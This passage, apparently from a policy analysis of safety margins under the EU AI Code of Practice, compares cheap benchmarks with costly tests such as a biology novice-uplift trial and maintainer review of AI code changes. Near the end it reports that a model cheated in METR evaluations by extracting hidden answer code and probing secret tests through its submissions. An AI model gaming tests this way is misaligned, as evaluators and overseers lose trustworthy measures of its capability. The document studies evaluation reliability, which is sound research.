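Measure 7.2 requires companies to describe their margins in a Model Report, which they give to the AI Office by the time they release a model. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to go ahead.

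A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report without delay that includes the details of the margin. The full report contains all evaluation results relevant to the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could use these to check whether the margin fits the test results.

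The public sees much less, because companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Summaries of Model Reports must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code does not explicitly require them to include the margin. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the chapter for limiting public scrutiny in this way.

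CSET also argued that companies cannot loosen their standards just before a release, because the Code requires them to define their risk tiers in advance. The margin may weaken this protection. A company must describe its tiers and acceptance criteria in a general safety framework, but the Code explicitly requires details of the margin only in the Model Report, which the company writes after testing. A company could therefore keep its tiers fixed and choose a smaller margin after seeing the scores. Testing laboratories avoid this problem by agreeing on the rule before they measure.

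### Lighter checks for "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code also reduces the requirements for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment. The company must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

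A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause that harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of both general and dangerous abilities. The company may ignore small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
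- The company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The company then doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report. These exemptions save work on models that are probably harmless, but they make some of the costly tests depend on the result of a cheap one.

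The Code asks for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in this comparison too, to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. Suppose each model answers a different set of 100 questions and gets about 60% right. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 6.9 points. To be 95% confident that the new model isn't better, the company would need it to score about 11 points lower. With 1,000 questions per model, the required gap would be about 3.6 points. Giving both models the same questions would usually reduce the gap further.

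Models with equal benchmark scores can also differ in a costly test. In the earlier example with twelve models, the residual scatter was 6 points. If the errors of two models are independent, the difference between their laboratory results has a standard deviation of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points. So a new model that matches the reference on the benchmark has a 5% chance of doing at least 14 points better in the laboratory.

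The comparison is more reliable when the new model is a modified version of the reference, because the benchmark's errors will probably be similar for both. If those errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation would fall to about 3.8 points and the corresponding gap to about 6. A company should therefore keep a wider margin when it compares unrelated models.

The reference model may be poorly understood. Models released before the Code can qualify as reference models without the full assessment, as long as the company has no good reason to consider them unsafe. If the company never gave an old model a costly test, a new model could inherit its status based on cheap tests alone. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

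### How signatories describe their margins

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it follows the Code. It promises "appropriate safety margins". Its one example is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which fits the Code's wording on uncertain assessments. But the framework does not quantify that doubt or any allowance for under-elicitation or past errors.

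According to the framework, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Since OpenAI regards elicitation results as lower bounds, this works only if the score is far enough below the threshold to allow for capabilities the evaluators failed to elicit.

OpenAI's framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and considers monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand. But the Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, and a company without a tier has no limit from which to keep a safety margin. Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks, so OpenAI may have given it more detail.

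OpenAI also reads one of the Code's exemptions loosely. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. One applies when a model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed, so several small improvements could use up part of the safety margin without an updated report.

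The current policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't give the size of their margins either. Google DeepMind's margin is the gap between its alert thresholds and its critical levels, while any margin at Anthropic is part of its overall argument that the risk is low.

METR's template repeats the Code's three kinds of uncertainty almost word for word. It adds that companies might base their allowance for under-elicitation on "historical precedent", but gives no number or method. In a November 2025 revision, METR warned that it did not consider the template state of the art or sufficient to make risks acceptable.

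The template is more specific about biological and chemical weapons. It presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well on relevant benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had added safeguards as a precaution. A company can overturn the presumption with better evidence, such as a laboratory trial. If a company published its scores, an outsider could check whether it had followed this rule. However, the rule is based on the judgement of three developers who were unsure.

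### Judging a margin without a number

There are good reasons for leaving out a number. A margin suitable for cyberattacks, where evaluators have many tests, would probably be too small for manipulation, where they have few. A fixed number could also become outdated as models improve faster or tests get better. Companies might also treat it as a target even when their own evidence justified a larger margin.

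The size of a margin is not enough to judge whether it is adequate. Suppose two companies each keep a margin of five points, but the residual scatter is 2 points at the first and 8 points at the second. Assuming normally distributed errors, a model at the company's limit has a 0.6% chance of having reached the threshold at the first company and a 27% chance at the second. An outsider therefore needs to know the scatter as well as the margin, and should also know how many pairs of results the scatter was estimated from.

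The Code's word "appropriate" gives regulators only a little to enforce. The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, through best practice or something more advanced. Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. If none of them calculates a margin, a company could argue that an informal judgement meets the standard. The AI Office could reply that testing laboratories have calculated guard bands for years.

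Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that companies don't have to disclose their choices about what counts as safe or as a conclusive evaluation. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For companies that have signed the Code, her criticism applies more to public disclosure than to disclosure to the AI Office, because Measure 7.2 requires them to explain the margin and the decision.

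The European Commission has published guidance on other parts of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who within a company is responsible for risk, and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications of outside evaluators. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, also spoke of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to take.

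In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes reserving costly tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. The study was written for the Commission's research centre and does not represent the Commission's position. The proposal would save money, but Vanschoren also warns that a model with lower general ability can still be dangerous in a particular way. Such a model might get only cheap tests under the proposal, unless its developer intended it for a high-risk use.

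The AI Office could ask companies for the calculations behind their margins, or test a model itself, but it needs enough experts to judge the answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In a November 2026 open letter, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

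## Biology: question tests compared with a laboratory trial

Under the EU's Code, companies should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. This is difficult in biology because researchers have rarely followed a cheap test with a costly one. The best evidence concerns models from mid-2025. Researchers gave the models sets of questions, watched novices use them on written and computer-based tasks, and ran a laboratory trial. The models did very well on the questions and helped novices a great deal with the written tasks. In the laboratory, novices with models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices without them.

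### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in April 2025, covers laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the test to a newer model, describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

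Each question lists several statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the correct ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, and averaged about 22%. This looks low because misjudging one statement makes the whole answer wrong. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get a five-statement question right about 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

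OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. One of the laboratory trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), explains that companies could use biology benchmark results to help rule out danger while models did worse than experts, but not once models did better. The VCT can't show whether a model that beats most virologists would be of much use to a novice.

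Shortened versions of the test are even less reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 questions in the full benchmark but leaves out the 172 that need images. With the remaining 107, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The omitted questions may also be more relevant to laboratory work, where people often have to judge an experiment by looking at it.

### Novices with models on written and computer-based tasks

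Uplift studies come closer to measuring the danger because they test people and not just models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on eight sets of tasks, including the VCT, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and others had only the internet.

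Zhang and colleagues found that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. They describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. The share itself rose about 3.5-fold.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

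Only ten of the 57 participants did the question-based tasks, each alternating between working with and without models, so the study can't show how much novices differ from one another. Models gave no benefit on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which may have left the models little to add, and had accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

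On many of the benchmarks, models working alone did better than novices using the models. In a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the novices using them scored 25%. The novices therefore didn't make full use of the models' ability, even when the task required only a written answer.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

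All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without guidance, and with low-risk materials, on five tasks that represent parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

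The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The researchers chose these companies' models because they scored highly on biology benchmarks, including the VCT.

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task:

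| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |
| Core: growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of the differences on the later four tasks was statistically significant among all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and people with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at this task with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). That comparison is weaker evidence because models might have affected who kept attending, and because the researchers made several comparisons.

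Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of people with models than without completed each of 21 steps. The step results are not independent, because people who finish a late step have usually finished the earlier ones too, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. Still, the models appear to have helped people get started and get further, though few finished.

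The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32, although people with models in the trial had succeeded 0.79 times as often as those without. The figures differ because the analysis assumes that models have related effects on different tasks, so better results at growing cells raise the estimate for the core sequence. If models help with some tasks and mislead people on others, that assumption could make the estimate too high.

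### What the main result rules out

The difference between the groups was 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error is:

√(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 3.8 points

The 95% interval is therefore −1.4 ± 7.5 points, or about −9 to +6. This rules out the effect the trial was designed to detect, a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. It also rules out a rise of 15 points, which was roughly what experts predicted.

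A doubling of the success rate remains possible. The paper's interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and even a one-sided 95% limit would be about 2.2. A doubling would be a rise of 6.6 points, which is just outside the interval for the difference in rates, but that comparison treats 6.6% as the exact success rate without models. That figure comes from only five successful people, and the interval for the ratio allows for this uncertainty.

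The costly test therefore needs its own safety margin. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that doubles novices' chance of success. Participants with models did slightly worse than those without, but the developer still could not use the trial to rule out a doubling with 95% confidence. Participants could use Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had added safeguards to that model as a precaution. The trial would not have settled whether it needed them.

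The main problem was the low success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling when models make no difference, a trial with a success rate of 6.6% would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as this one had. If 30% of people succeeded without models, about 76 per group would be enough. Researchers could raise the success rate by giving people more time or easier tasks, but success at easier tasks is weaker evidence that someone could make a dangerous virus.

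The trial was itself a substitute for measuring harm. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. A companion survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. Given that fivefold difference, the median forecaster's probability of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

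### Why the tests disagreed

One explanation is that question tests exaggerate how much a model can help a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over time, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

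Expert forecasts erred in the same direction. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The median forecast was that 12% of people would succeed without models and 27% with them. Virologists predicted 30% and 40%, while superforecasters came closer with 8% and 16%. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but a developer relying on the virologists would have expected far more success, both with and without models, than the trial found.

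Critics of this explanation can point to the trial's size and to participants' inexperience with models. About 40% of those with models never showed the model a picture, though pictures might have helped them work out what had gone wrong. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use models well, and METR notes that other people may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. However, the trial found no clear sign that people who used models more were more successful at growing cells, so even if inexperience was the problem, more practice of the same kind might not have solved it.

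New evidence suggests the models' mistakes were a large part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes a reanalysis of the trial by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published in November 2026. The reanalysis examined the DNA task, on which people with models had done slightly worse than those without. Before starting the laboratory part, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

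According to the original analysis, 60 people with models requested materials and 56 of them asked for the correct ones, but many also asked for incorrect ones. The participants' notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who had a chance of succeeding, and 12 of them (41%) did. The models had often given wrong advice about which materials and method to use.

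If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, the success rate for the whole group of 77 would have been about 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that better advice could have made a substantial difference even with no improvement in manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions, so they expect that future trials could find more uplift. SecureBio has an interest in the question because its researchers helped to create the VCT, but the notebook evidence is fairly direct.

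These explanations are compatible. In mid-2025, models helped novices in the laboratory less than their high scores on question tests suggested, partly because the models failed at practical choices, which the tests had not predicted. The trial was too small to show how large this gap was, and it may have narrowed since.

### Results arrive after the models have changed

The trial's participants started on 26 June 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months later. According to METR, companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before it ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended.

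Time is a bigger obstacle to running such trials than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. But developers can run a benchmark again on every new model, while setting up the trial took four people more than a year. METR expects later trials to be quicker and proposes running one about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean.

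Even then, if each trial took eight months from its first session to publication, the latest published result would always concern models that were available 8 to 14 months earlier. Recent estimates for software suggest that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 4 to 11 in that time. Models may improve more slowly at laboratory biology.

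A developer must therefore extrapolate any correction based on old results. The 1.42-fold gain in the laboratory is an increase of 42%, about a sixth of the 250% increase in the 3.5-fold gain on written tasks. If a newer model raised novices' scores on written tasks sixfold, a correction based on this ratio would predict a 1.8-fold gain in the laboratory. Using the upper limit of 2.62 instead of 1.42 would raise the prediction to about 4.2-fold.

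Neither figure allows for change in the relationship between the tests. If newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in 2025, the laboratory gain will be a larger share of the written gain. The old correction will then underestimate the laboratory gain, and a developer that uses it will risk clearing an unsafe model.

The trial also provides less information for such a correction than its size suggests. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies, so the trial produced one result for all of them together, while a prediction bound requires a separate result for each of many models. METR points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly simple. But splitting the same participants among more models would make each result less certain, and this trial already had too few successes.

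After learning the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only modest gains. They predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the first result and may have overcorrected. The reanalysis gives some reason to expect larger gains, but Rodriguez and colleagues described trials with more advanced models as still to come.

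Developers can also make their cheap tests more like laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. Many benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work also produces failed experiments and unclear images. Such a test might have detected more of the models' practical mistakes in 2025. It still can't show whether a novice would notice a mistake or could do the physical work, so developers would need to check it against a trial too.

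METR accepts that companies will release models before a trial is finished, and argues that this can be reasonable if they can tighten the safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is low. A company can tighten safeguards later if it runs the model on its own computers. Once it has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded, so a worrying trial result would come too late.

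## Software: automated grading compared with human review

The biology trial produced one combined result for all the models its participants used. Software yields far more evidence about each model, because a model can write hundreds of code changes and evaluators can give each one both a cheap test and a costly test. The cheap test is a set of automated checks, and the costly test is a review by the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

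### How hidden tests grade a code change

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from a real report, such as a description of a bug, that somebody has since resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark grades a model's change to the code. One group of tests fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. Another group passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and its change gets credit only if it passes every test.

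Once the tests exist, a computer can run them on any number of changes with little extra effort. But the tests check only what the code does. Maintainers also want the code to be readable and to come with its own documentation and tests.

### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated grading with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts (95% interval ±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, each for a different task. None was good enough to accept as it stood, including the four that had passed the tests.

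| Problem found in review | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The four passing changes still had some value, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one acceptable, about a third of the time the average task had taken a human developer. The sample is also very small. If half of all passing changes were acceptable, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

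A larger study by METR (2026), published in March, addressed several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even after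 the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The 68% is based on 47 changes, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's intervals leave out. The model with 34% accepted would have an adjusted rate of 62% if the true figure were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. Human review can also be wrong, as signoff can in chip design.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, some for breaking other code and some for not solving the problem, and the mix of reasons varied between models. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of Opus 4's failures were due only to code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

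The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so a developer can't simply subtract 24 points from a new model's score. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates (standard error 5.5), which is weak evidence that the gap was growing. When METR counted only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

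METR also converted the results into time horizons, its measure of task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the automated tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length, but a gap this large would affect any threshold expressed in hours of work.

If a developer's capability threshold concerns useful software work, lenient tests cause false alarms. Raising the score at which the developer acts could instead lead to false clearances, because the models had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. The maintainers' standards are also wrong for some dangers. An attacker doesn't need readable, documented code, so only rejections for code that didn't work matter for a cybersecurity threshold.

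### Tests that reject correct solutions

Automated tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had tests or descriptions so flawed that even a perfect programmer would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

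In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data it uses. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

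About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If models could solve none of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so a model could have become much more capable while its score hardly moved. A developer relying on that score could have wrongly cleared the model for deployment.

METR's maintainers found far fewer errors of this kind. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. The two results are compatible. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely, and counted any solution that worked, while METR counted only those that maintainers would accept. METR's sample was also not random, and it was small enough that one error in 27 problems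 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 16%.

OpenAI's audit left out problems that models usually pass. Most tests that accept bad solutions would belong to those problems, so the audit would have missed them.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The audit found overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading descriptions, which could cause valid solutions to fail, as well as tests that checked too little, which could let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers chose insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and OpenAI's AI-assisted reviewers did so in 4.1%.

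If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80%, then at least 10% of all the tasks are broken ones that the model passed. The tests for those tasks may have been too lenient, or the model may have guessed or already known what they required.

### Problems the model has seen in training

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects whose code many AI developers use for training, so a model may have seen a problem and its solution before being evaluated. This exposure is a separate fault from bad tests because it raises a model's score even when the tests are perfect.

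To check whether models had seen the problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

This knowledge helped models pass flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, about 6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one problem, the tests required a setting that was missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

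Human review would not reliably catch a model that has memorised the original fix. The model can submit a change that the maintainers have already accepted once, so it will pass their review as well as the automated tests. The two results will then agree without showing how the model handles a new problem. Evaluators need problems that the model can't have seen, and OpenAI plans to invest in privately written ones.

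Training exposure raises a model's score and overly strict tests lower it. These errors can partly cancel out, so the score may look plausible even when both are large. A later model that has seen more or fewer of the solutions will have a different overall error, so a correction based on the earlier model will be wrong for it.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as passing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to learn what the secret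 tests contained.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under the usual method, statistical error could make the true figure about 3.5 times as high as the estimate. Counting the cheating as success makes the estimate itself at least 24 times as high. The developer in the earlier example expected harm from a model that could do 40-hour tasks, so whether this model was above or below that limit would depend on the scoring rule. A guard band calculated from the first row's interval would not cover the difference between the two scoring rules.

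None of the treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because evaluators don't find out whether it could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used the general trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

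A developer could choose its scoring rule before the test and also publish the results under alternative rules. If the results fall on different sides of the threshold, more attempts at the same tasks won't resolve the disagreement. The developer needs tasks that don't allow cheating, or people to check what the model did.

### Correcting an automated score with a few reviews

When evaluators have a clear rule for what counts as acceptable work, they can use a small number of human reviews to correct a large number of automated results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this:

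estimate = average cheap result − average of (cheap result − costly result) on the reviewed cases

The subtracted term measures how far automated grades exceed human grades, and reviewers calculate it from cases that have both. The correction works even if the automated grader is badly biased.

In an invented example, a developer runs automated tests on 1,000 changes written by a new model, and 60% pass. The developer runs the same tests on another 100 of the model's changes, chosen at random, and has maintainers review all 100. Sixty pass the tests, and the maintainers accept 35 of those and none of the 40 that failed. The pass rate in this sample is 25 points higher than the acceptance rate, so the developer estimates that maintainers would accept 60% − 25% = 35% of the original 1,000 changes.

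The standard error combines the uncertainty in the correction with the uncertainty in the automated score:

√(variance of the differences/n + variance of the cheap results/N)

Here n is 100, the number of reviewed changes, and N is 1,000, the number of other changes. The difference is 1 for a quarter of the reviewed changes and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The variance of the automated results is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The standard error is therefore √(0.1875/100 + 0.24/1,000), or about 4.6 percentage points. With the reviews alone, it would be √(0.35 × 0.65/100), or about 4.8 points, so the thousand automated results improve the estimate very little.

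The correction can make the estimate less precise when the test is more lenient. If the maintainers had accepted only 20 of the 100 changes, the standard error would be 5.1 points with the correction and 4.0 without it.

The remedy is to apply only part of the correction. Suppose that by chance 66 of the reviewed changes had passed the tests instead of 60, and the maintainers had accepted 38. Reviews alone would give 38%, which is too high because the sample was unusually good. The full correction gives 60 − 28 = 32%, which is too low because it subtracts six points for the six extra passing changes, when only three or four of them should be acceptable. Giving the correction a weight of about 0.53 lowers the estimate from 38% to 34.8%, close to the original 35%.

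*PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose this weight from the data, and reports that the resulting estimate is essentially never worse than using reviews alone or the full correction. In the original example, the best weight lowers the standard error from 4.8 to 3.9 points. To be 95% confident that the model's true acceptance rate is below a limit, the developer then needs a guard band of about 6.4 points instead of 7.8.

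Running more automated tests hardly improves on this. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) explains that, with the ideal weight and unlimited automated results, the variance falls to (1 − ρ²) times that of human reviews alone, where ρ is the correlation between automated and human results. The correlation in the example is 0.6, so automated testing can remove at most 36% of the variance.

| Correlation between the two tests | Variance removed | Standard error with 100 reviews |
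|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 4.6 points |
| 0.6 | 36% | 3.8 points |
| 0.8 | 64% | 2.9 points |
| 0.95 | 90% | 1.5 points |

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) expresses the same limit in terms of the share of human judgements that automated tests save when comparing two systems. This share is ρ² × U/(L + U), where L is the number of human-reviewed cases and U the number with only an automated result. With 100 reviewed cases, 1,000 others and a correlation ρ of 0.6, the saving is 33%, so the developer would need almost 150 reviews to get the same precision without the automated tests.

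In the example, the correlation can't exceed 0.6, because the tests pass 60% of changes and only 35% are acceptable. To raise it above that, the developer would have to make the tests reject more of the unacceptable changes, perhaps by adding checks on documentation and code quality.

An important advantage of this method over the guard bands calculated earlier from twelve models is that the developer doesn't have to assume a new model's errors will resemble those of older ones. Each reviewed change provides both a cheap and a costly test result for the new model itself. But the method requires a costly test made up of many small pieces that people can judge separately, so it wouldn't work for an eight-week laboratory trial.

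The reviewed cases must also be a random sample of the cases the developer cares about. A correction from METR's three projects might not be right for the other nine in SWE-bench Verified, let alone for a company's private code. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the automated grades must be independent of the reviewed data. If a team adjusts an AI grader until it agrees with the 100 reviews, the grader will look more accurate on those changes than it is on others, and the correction will be too small.

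### Choosing how many changes to review, and which

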